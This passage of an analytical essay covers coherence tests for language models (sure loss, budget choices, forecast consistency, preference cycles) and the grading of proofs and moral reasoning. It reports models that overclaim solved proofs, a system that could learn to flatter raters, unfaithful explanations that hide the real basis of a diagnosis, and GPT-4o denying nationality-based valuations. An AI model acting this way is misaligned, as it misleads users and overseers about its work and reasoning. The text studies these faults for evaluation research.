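| −0.5 on no rain | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The model's *sure loss* is therefore 0.05 per unit staked. For coherent answers it is always zero.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the probabilities are coherent, every bet at those odds has an expected profit of zero, so no combination of bets can profit in every state. For the other half, we can plot the two forecasts as a point on a graph. Coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but (0.6, 0.5) does not. The direction from that point back to the line gives the bettor's stakes. With more events, the line becomes a solid figure with the possible outcomes at its corners, but the argument is the same.

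The calculation covers all the answers together because answers can be coherent in pairs but incoherent as a set. If a model gives each of three rival candidates a 40% chance of winning an election, any two of the forecasts add up to 80%, which is possible, but all three add up to 120%, which is not. A bettor who stakes a third of a dollar against each candidate is sure to gain almost 7 cents. If a model's sure loss is zero, the same answers will pass any other test of coherence.

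Andrews recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. But he would penalise a model whose probabilities change when a tester describes the same event in different words.

### Choices from a budget

Andrews extends the idea to choices. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, it buys two apples and four pears. When the prices are swapped, it buys four apples and two pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8. So it picked each basket over the other with money to spare, and no ranking that favors more fruit over less can explain both choices.

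The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some such ranking fits a set of choices if and only if no choices in the set conflict in this way, either directly or through a chain of choices. One measure of the conflict is how far we would have to shrink the budgets to remove it. Here we would have to shrink them by 20%, because with $8 to spend the model would have had nothing left over after buying the other basket, so it scores 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, which is higher than people score in comparable experiments. But it only had to divide its money between two goods, which leaves fewer ways for its choices to conflict.

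A third test combines beliefs with preferences. Suppose a model can buy any quantity of two kinds of ticket, one paying $5 if it rains and the other $5 if it stays dry. With $10 to spend and both kinds at $1, it buys six rain tickets and four dry ones. If an extra dollar is never worth more to someone who already has more, this makes sense only if the buyer thinks rain is at least as likely as dry weather. Dry tickets then go up to $2, and with $11 the model buys three rain tickets and four dry ones, which makes sense only if the buyer thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. The choices pass Afriat's test, because the first set of tickets would have cost $14 the second time, but no single probability of rain fits both. Echenique and Saito worked out the general rule in 2015. Andrews found no study that had applied it to language models.

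### Forecasts that should agree

Researchers have much more evidence about forecasts. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) collected questions from two forecasting websites and from news articles, and had a language model write other questions logically related to them. They asked a forecasting system each question separately, so that it couldn't adjust its answers to fit one another, and applied ten consistency checks to the answers.

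Paleka and colleagues also measured inconsistency by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but in a market where errors near 0% and 100% lose more money. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite have the same sure loss as forecasts of 60% and 50%, because each pair's total is ten points away from 100%. But their measure is more than five times as high for the first pair. They counted a violation whenever the measure was at least as high as it is for the second pair, which is the rain example above.

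The table gives results for four of the checks. The violation rates are for o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, on questions from the websites. The correlations are between a forecaster's inconsistency and its squared error. They exclude any forecaster that did worse than answering 50% every time.

| What should hold | o1-mini's violations | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
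|---|---|---|---|
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| An event is no more likely than something it implies | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The chance of *A*, times the chance of *B* if *A* happens, equals the chance of both | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

For a combined score covering all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. Paleka and colleagues hope that such checks can give early warning about long-range forecasts, and have published 3,000 of them for questions that resolve by 2028. However, a model's error rate on a general knowledge exam also correlated with its squared error, at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the link between coherence and accuracy may simply reflect the fact that better models do better at both. (A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical tests, did better, at 0.85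 and 0.66.)

If coherence itself made forecasts accurate, making a model more coherent should improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted the answers until they fitted together. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but not reliably on other checks, and they did not become reliably more accurate.

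Changing 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error of the two forecasts whether or not it rains, as the theorem about proper scoring rules implies. But it lowers the total by only 0.005, and if it rains, the forecast of rain gets worse. This suggests that a model whose weather forecasts are badly wrong needs better information about the weather.

Training a model for accuracy can improve its coherence in some respects while damaging it in others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions from the news, such as which country would host the COP30 climate conference. They rewarded it for correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not for consistency. Its average inconsistency on Paleka and colleagues' long-range questions still fell by 15%. (The paper's main text gives the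 improvement as 44%, but the results for the ten checks average 15%.) Inconsistency between the forecast for two events happening together and the forecasts for each event fell by 75%, but inconsistency between forecasts for an event and its opposite rose by 46%. That rise may be partly because only about 2,000 further training questions had yes-or-no answers.

### Puzzles, questionnaires and games

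Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave models a much wider range of tests, mostly from research on people. Some of these concern coherence. One tests whether rewording the same options changes a model's choice, which it should not. Another tests whether a model wrongly judges "*A* and *B*" to be more likely than *A*. GPT-4, GPT-4o and several other strong models showed most of the decision-making biases less often than people do. But, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, these puzzles may have been in the models' training data. Freshly generated problems like those Andrews recommends reduce this risk.

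Other parts of the benchmark measure something other than coherence. In questionnaires about their own thinking, every model rated its decision-making as more rational than people rate theirs. The games are harder to interpret. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A model scores higher for betraying when the game has only one round, and a pair of models scores higher for cooperating when it goes on indefinitely. These standards are reasonable for players who want only their own points, but a player who cared about the other's points could cooperate in a single round without being incoherent. The score for the single-round game therefore depends on which goals the researchers assume.

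### Coherent and wrong

Andrews states that coherence is not enough for good behaviour. A model could pass every test he proposes and still have terrible beliefs and goals, like the gambler who consistently overrates her chance of a six. He therefore wants developers to use the tests alongside other measures. Paleka and colleagues give a simpler example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question. It would pass the checks on rewording and on opposites without knowing anything.

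Failing a coherence test is more informative than passing one. If a model's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 110%, we know that at least one of them is wrong by any standard, without waiting to see whether it rains. This makes incoherence a symptom of inaccuracy, but leaves open whether it matters for any other reason. The argument that a clever bettor could take money from an incoherent model is not very strong, since most models never bet.

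Suppose a farmer relies on the model and covers her hay if the chance of rain is above 55%. If she asks how likely rain is, the model gives 60%, so she covers the hay. If she asks how likely it is to stay dry, the model gives 50%, which implies a 50% chance of rain, so she leaves the hay uncovered. Her decision depends on how she phrases the question, even though the weather is the same. Both answers could be close to the truth, and a good average score would hide the problem.

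A defender of the success account can reply that one of the two decisions has worse prospects, so the fault still lies in the results. That seems right for forecasts. The defender can add that correcting the incoherence in the two probabilities lowers their total error in every outcome. For questions whose answers eventually become known, success can explain most of the value of coherence, even though a coherent system may be very inaccurate.

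### Do models have coherent preferences?

Preferences, unlike predictions, usually can't be checked against an outcome. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had them pick the one they preferred. The researchers varied the order of the options and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in one triple out of four. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. A single numerical score for each outcome also predicted the choices better as models got larger, and the researchers concluded that coherent values emerge with scale.

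Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models for coherence using outcomes that differ by degrees. Anyone who would choose an adequate generator over a bicycle should also choose an excellent generator over the bicycle. The researchers had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each of 100 outcomes, mostly about politics, money and human well-being. Each tested model then chose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. It passed against one of those other outcomes if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

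On average, models passed only 59.5% of the comparisons, although they picked the better version 97% of the time when shown two versions side by side. Larger models did not consistently do better. With reasoning switched off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25%, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Letting them reason before answering raised these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Each outcome has six steps from its worst version to its best, and one small dip in how often the model chooses it is enough to fail. If the dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about one step in twelve went the wrong way. A model could easily make mistakes that often between neighbouring versions and still almost never produce a cycle among outcomes as different as parrots and property rights. Ajayi and colleagues also accept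 that models may have been unable to tell some neighbouring versions apart.

The test can also be too lenient. A model passes if it always chooses the bicycle, however good the generator. That may be reasonable, but a model can therefore pass by ignoring the improvements, much as a forecaster can pass some checks by always answering 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80%, and was also the least likely to show a clear upward trend as the versions improved.

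Mazeika and colleagues' results also show that coherence guarantees little about a model's values. They calculated how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for lives in another, and found that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Preferences like these can still be free of cycles and fit a numerical score perfectly.

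### Options that nobody can rank

Andrews notes that some researchers dispute whether rational choice theory is the right foundation for judging language models. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to doubt it, including that some values may be impossible to weigh against each other. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone might reasonably rank neither option above the other without being indifferent between them.

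In that case, if the risk of poverty fell a little, staying would be better than before, but the person might still be unable to rank it against leaving. A test that accepts only A or B as an answer gives them no way to say so. They might answer "stay" the first time and "leave" after the improvement, which Ajayi and colleagues' test would count as a failure. In their results, models with reasoning switched on passed on 89% of comparisons about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom, where values that resist ranking seem more likely. That fits the objection, but the figure for personal freedom comes from only three of the 100 outcomes.

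The usual argument against such gaps in a ranking is that they let a trader exploit you. You might swap the improved democracy for the secure country, then swap that for the original democracy, and end up with something worse than you started with. Tan and colleagues answer that you can avoid this, without completing your ranking, by never accepting an option that is worse than one you have already turned down.

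They also object that coherence can take an impractical amount of computation, and that one can describe any behaviour, even doing nothing, as maximising some utility function. The second objection does not apply to Andrews's shopping test, which assumes that more of each good is better, so a buyer can fail it, as the fruit buyer did. Finally, they suggest that AI systems may only need to be coherent within a given task, because people have different aims and duties as parents and as workers. Andrews's advice to test one role at a time partly addresses this. The objection also applies less to de Finetti's theorem than to tests of preferences, although the theorem requires a single number from a forecaster who might more honestly give a range.

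### Mathematical and ethical answers

Coherence tests can catch mathematical mistakes without an answer key. If a system gives Goldbach's conjecture a 95% chance of being true for all even numbers above 4, but a 90% chance of being true for those up to 10³⁰, it has made a mistake, because the first claim implies the second.

However, demanding full coherence would be unreasonable. To calculate a sure loss, a tester has to list the possible states of the world. Goldbach's conjecture is either true in all of them or false in all of them, so the tester would already need to know whether it is true. In practice, testers can only check relations between statements that they already understand. Andrews points to logical induction as a related standard for logical statements, and it requires only that no fast trader can make unlimited profits.

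Passing such checks also does little to show that a system's answers are correct. A program that keeps only the last digit of every result would pass every test of this kind, but nearly all its answers to large sums would be wrong. For example, it gives 8 for 17 × 24, 0 for 17 × 20 and 8 for 17 × 4, and the last two add up to the first, as they should. A proof or a single correct calculation would reveal the fault.

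Ethical answers have no such independent check, so the value of coherence is harder to explain by accurate prediction. If a system condemns the secret transplant for one visitor and approves of it for another, while maintaining that the visitors don't differ in any relevant way, its reasoning is faulty. We can see this without knowing which verdict is right, or even whether there is a right one. Coherence seems to matter in its own right in such cases, provided testers let the system decline to rank options it has no grounds for ranking.

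Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. A test comparing its stated principles with its choices would expose the conflict. Developers could make its answers coherent either by training it to choose as if all lives counted equally or by training it to admit that it ranks them by nationality.

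## Judging the steps as well as the answer

Either kind of training could let GPT-4o pass a coherence test. Looking at how each version reaches its choices could help show which one reasons better. Mathematics is the easiest place to try this, because a proof's steps are written out and anyone can check them.

### Right answers without proofs

One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is about Pascal's triangle, which has 1, 2, 1 as its third row. The task is to find every *k* for which the average of the *k*th powers of the numbers in a row is a whole number in every row. In the third row, taking *k* to be 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6. This suggests that even numbers work and odd ones don't, which is correct. The hard part is proving that an even *k* works in all of the infinitely many rows, which a few minutes of arithmetic can't do.

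Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the contest's six problems to eleven language models and had people with olympiad experience mark the proofs. Leading models were already doing about as well as top human competitors in contests that require only a numerical answer, but on these proofs the best model scored 12.6 out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored 2 or less. Many models treated a pattern in small cases as a proof, and they almost always presented the problem as solved. QwQ correctly worked out that every even *k* meets the condition in the Pascal problem, then gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed final answer.

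*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) scored the same solutions on both their answers and their steps. A simple problem of this type is to determine how *a* + *b* compares with 2√(*ab*) when *a* and *b* are positive. If both are 1, the two sides are equal, and if they are 1 and 4, the sides are 5 and 4. These examples are enough to guess that *a* + *b* is never smaller, but a proof must show that the difference between the sides, (√*a* − √*b*)², cannot be negative. One automated judge checked the answer, and four others checked for reliance on examples, logical gaps, unjustified rounding and arithmetic mistakes. Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of the 200 test problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five judges. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the arithmetic judge agreed with human markers only 71% of the time.

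Models improved quickly after that. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, whereas the best model available before the 2025 contest had scored just under 5%. According to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad under grading that gave no marks to a proof missing an essential step.

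A gap remains on research-level problems. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collects these problems from mathematicians, who mark the proofs themselves. Many of the problems also have follow-up questions with a definite answer. Dekoninck and colleagues take questions from recent papers and ask for final answers to some and, for others, proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language.

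| Source | Model | Right final answers | Sound or complete solutions | Same questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | yes |
| Schmitt and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 75% | about 49% | partly |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 35.8% | no |

The last row exaggerates the gap, because a Lean proof also requires the model to turn every step into code. But the two kinds of test rank models differently. Claude Opus 5.5 got fewer final answers right than GPT-6.1 Sol (79.8%) but more Lean proofs (47.2%).

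First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has experts referee proofs of unpublished research results. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got seven of the ten problems right in the third batch, released in October 2026, and a system called ProofCouncil got nine. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could receive a negative score, while a blank page or an admitted partial result received zero. This scoring rewards systems for recognising when they have failed, as a penalty for wrong answers does with factual questions. The models of 2025 hardly ever recognised their failures, but some models now do it well. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to prove claims that recent papers had refuted, none of its 168 responses claimed a proof. It identified the claim as false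 in 77 of them and admitted in the other 91 that it could not prove it.

A correct proof can also disappoint its readers. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), one referee described a correct solution as following the known human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Marking each step for validity gives no credit for the understanding Thurston wanted from proofs.

### What a proof checker settles

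A proof in Lean removes most doubt about validity, but the proved theorem may still be a mistranslation of the intended one, as Gasarch noted. For example, it is true but difficult to prove that there is a fixed number *k* such that every even number is a sum of at most *k* primes. If a translator reverses the order of two phrases, the claim becomes that for every even number there is a *k* such that the number is a sum of at most *k* primes. This is trivial, since every even number is a sum of 2s. Lean would accept the trivial proof of the second claim, and a careless reader could think it had established the first.

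Mistakes like this occur in practice. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of graduate algebra problems translated into Lean, used a language model to look for statements that pass the automatic checks but have a reversed phrase, the wrong mathematical object or a weakened assumption. Among models that translated in a single attempt, the one that passed the automatic checks most often was less faithful to the original problems than GPT-5. Human reviewers still make the final decision.

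A proof checker also does not show whether a result is new or worth having. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing solutions in published papers that the keeper of the problem list did not know about. Checking those solutions in Lean would have confirmed that they were correct, but would not have shown that they were already published.

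### When the answer key is wrong

Grading by answers doesn't entirely avoid such judgements, because someone has to produce the right answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. They graded only the final answers, which were numbers that were hard to guess. At first they thought GPT-6 Astra had got several of them wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

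If success had meant agreeing with the key, Astra's correct answers would still have counted as failures wherever the key was wrong. The experts had to go through the derivations again to correct the key, so the answer-based score depended on someone judging the steps. Checking only the answers that disagree with the key is also risky, because it can raise a system's score but never lower it. If an expert and a system used the same wrong formula, their answers would match and nobody would check them. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, cautions that numerical agreement alone does not make an analytical argument valid.

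Faulty answer keys are common in difficult tests. *FrontierMath*, a set of 350 hard mathematics problems, had errors in 42% of them, and its maintainers revised 135 problems and removed 12, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). Dekoninck and colleagues once selected problems that the best models could not solve. Late in the process they had 24 left, and more careful checking showed that half of these were flawed. Selecting unsolved problems tends to pick out flawed ones because every competent solver will "fail" a question whose key is wrong. As systems improve, errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

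### Correcting how a system thinks

In 2020 the AI researcher Abram Demski asked how a system could learn to think correctly if nobody could score or teach it perfectly. His main example was language. Children learn to speak correctly from adults who make mistakes. Linguists cannot state all the rules, and even a native speaker's opinion about a sentence can be wrong. Yet almost everyone learns, and some people end up speaking better than their teachers.

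Demski concluded from this that a system should treat any score as fallible, because every score leaves something out. The system should also be able to reinterpret a correction later, because the correction may be mistaken or mean something different from what it seems to mean. Teachers should be able to correct the system's answer and also how it reached that answer, which Demski called *process-level feedback*.

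He argued that some faults are hard to correct without judging the reasoning itself. Suppose a system learns what people want from their ratings of its work. It could hypothesize that people want whatever they rate highly, or that ratings reflect their wishes imperfectly, since flattery can raise a rating. The first hypothesis may well predict the ratings better, but a system that acts on it has a reason to flatter people. Rewarding accurate predictions of ratings therefore encourages the wrong hypothesis, whereas a teacher who could see the reasoning could reject that hypothesis directly. A defender of the success account can reply that the system should have predicted something other than ratings, but would then need a record of what people really want, which the ratings were supposed to provide.

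Rejecting one faulty hypothesis can make another with the same fault more likely. A system might give four hypotheses probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, where the first two share a fault. If a teacher notices the fault in the first and rejects that hypothesis, the other three rise to 50%, 33% and 17%, because they must now add up to 100%. To learn the intended lesson, the system has to work out what kind of hypothesis the teacher was rejecting.

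### Who corrects the corrector?

Having one part of a system judge hypotheses leads to a regress, because that part can also have faults and another part would have to judge it. Wherever the series stops, there is nothing to correct the last part's mistakes.

Demski's answer was a single learner with no separate part at the top. It would accept corrections to any of its thinking, including how it interprets corrections. It would also apply what it learned at one level to all the others, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, which is useful at every level. People would then have to give feedback at only a few levels.

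Demski sketched a first version using *quantilizers*, programs that choose at random from the best few per cent of a set of fairly safe options. A flaw in the score therefore does less damage than if they always took the top option. In the sketch, quantilizers also choose the scores and safe options that other quantilizers use, until another round changes nothing. Demski himself pointed out two serious problems. The system could not reinterpret a correction after receiving it, and bad initial rules could select harmless-looking successors with hidden faults, then disappear before anyone corrected them. Another objection is that people giving feedback on abstract rules often miss things they would notice at once in a concrete case.

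People who grade proofs now deal with a small part of this regress by hand. For the 2026 USAMO, Dekoninck and colleagues had a language model write marking schemes, and found that some were too rigid to accept valid approaches. They rewrote most of the schemes, then discovered during marking that small details of wording had caused the automated judges to mark incorrectly. They were correcting the proofs, the marking schemes and the automated judges, and what they learned at each stage helped with the others.

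Automated judges have become much better but still need this supervision. In 2025, one model gave its own USAMO proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human markers gave them 0.9. On the 2026 contest, GPT-5.4's marks for three models were all within one percentage point of the final human marks, but the human markers had read the automated judges' explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that submitted six proofs to the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad after its own panel of checkers had passed them. The official graders gave four of the proofs full marks and the other two a total of two points. Refereeing whole papers is harder. *K2-Horizon* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra identified every known fault in only 92 of 200 papers.

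Human experts are not a perfect standard either. When Schmitt and colleagues had different mathematicians mark the same proofs from 0 to 3, they gave the same mark 56% of the time and came within one point 90% of the time. Marks chosen at random would match 25% of the time and come within one point 62.5% of the time. Some disagreement may come from different ideas of what a proof needs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two marking policies. Leaving out a difficult argument that the proof needs is a substantial fault under the first, but a minor one under the second if the solution states the missing claim and gives a plausible route to it. The first policy suits an olympiad and the second suits experts reading a sketch, so two markers can disagree about whether a proof passes without either making a mistake.

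None of this shows that proof grading is arbitrary. When two markers disagree about whether a line follows, they can usually fill in the gap or find a counterexample. The regress does not have to end in a perfect judge if people can keep finding and correcting mistakes at any level.

### Grading moral reasoning

It is less clear that this works in ethics. Suppose two systems conclude that a surgeon should not secretly kill a visitor to save five patients. The first system reasons that the visitor has not agreed to die and that rescuing others does not justify using him. The second system reasons that the visitor pays taxes, and it would approve of the killing if he were unemployed. Grading by verdict gives them equal marks, but most people would say the first system reasons better.

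A marker can assess much of this without knowing the right verdict. They can check whether the system's facts are right, whether it leaves out anyone the decision affects, and whether its conclusion follows from its reasons. People ask similar questions about a proof. Hiding the verdict until the end could keep it from influencing the marks.

The difficulty is deciding how much weight each consideration should have. A marking scheme might have ten items, eight about facts and logic and two about whether saving four more lives can outweigh the wrong of killing someone. Two markers with opposed moral views could agree on the first eight, giving 80% agreement, and still disagree about the question that divides the surgeon's two colleagues. Two markers who had studied under the same teacher might agree on all ten because they share an outlook. High agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a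 correct standard in ethics than in mathematics, where a marker can support a low mark with a counterexample. Reporting the two groups of items separately would be more informative than combining them in a single score for moral reasoning.

This fits Wei Dai's worry that philosophical ability will lag behind abilities that are easier to check. Developers could train a system on the eight items with some confidence, but training it on the other two would teach it the markers' moral opinions.

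### Steps as a sign of future success

A defender of the success account can welcome the grading of steps, because on that account a way of reasoning is bad only if it leads to bad results. Someone who trusts a pattern because it holds in a few small cases will be right about Pascal's triangle and wrong about Pólya's conjecture, which eventually fails. The defender would mark down the correct guess about Pascal's triangle because the habit behind it will produce wrong answers elsewhere.

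Grading a model's steps may add little to some predictions. Dekoninck and colleagues compared 28 models on their own final-answer questions and on the hardest part of *FrontierMath*, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95. Final-answer scores alone can therefore predict very well which model will get more answers right on the next test. Schmitt and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.51, between marks for proofs and marks for final answers to related questions. Grading proofs only to forecast answers would often waste experts' time.

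The defender has two good replies. First, the correlation of 0.95 is between the average scores of whole models, weak and strong, so it is little help in deciding whether to trust one answer. A gap in the steps is a useful warning there. Second, a system can succeed or fail at producing valid proofs, so its marks for one set of proofs may predict its marks for the next. But this second reply makes validity part of what counts as success. The steps then matter because a valid proof is the goal, whether or not they help anyone predict an answer.

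### Explanations that do not describe the reasoning

Grading written steps also assumes that they are connected to how the system reached its answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) quotes earlier research that found that language models "often arrive at correct answers through incorrect reasoning". When the steps are wrong but the answer is right, the system may have been lucky, or it may have found the answer another way and written the steps to go with it. In the second case, the explanation is called *unfaithful*.

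In mathematics this can be harmless. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a picture and find a proof a month later. The proof does not describe how she came to believe the theorem, but it is still a good reason to accept it, and readers can check the proof without knowing anything about her. The same is true when a system starts from a memorized answer and then writes a valid proof of it.

Elsewhere, an explanation often also has to report accurately how the system reached its answer. Suppose a system diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays by relying on a mark in the corner of the image, which shows that the patient came from the emergency ward, but explains each diagnosis by pointing to a cloudy patch on the lung. If 80 of 100 emergency patients have pneumonia and 10 of 100 others do, the system will be right about 170 of the 200. A doctor who checked its explanations might approve most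 of them, because many of the patients would have cloudy patches. At a hospital that does not mark its images, the system would miss every case of pneumonia.

Process-level feedback on written explanations might not correct this fault. If the doctor rewarded the system for describing patches more carefully, it could learn to write better descriptions but still rely on the mark. To correct the reasoning itself, people would need a way to find out what it was.

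The success account helps here. The explanation implies that removing the patch would change the diagnosis and that removing the mark would not, and researchers can test both predictions by editing the image. If removing the mark does change the diagnosis, the explanation has led to a false prediction about the system's behaviour. Scoring such predictions can reveal an unfaithful explanation even when the diagnoses are accurate, provided somebody thinks to test the mark.

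The same method works for moral verdicts. Suppose a system's verdict is that the surgeon must not kill the visitor, and its stated reason is that the visitor has not agreed to it. Researchers can change only the visitor's job, nationality or age. If the verdict changes, the stated reason was not the whole reason. But a system could also give the verdict that killing the visitor is acceptable because he is a foreigner, and change that verdict exactly when his nationality changes. Its explanation would be faithful and would predict its behaviour perfectly, but the reason would still be a bad one.
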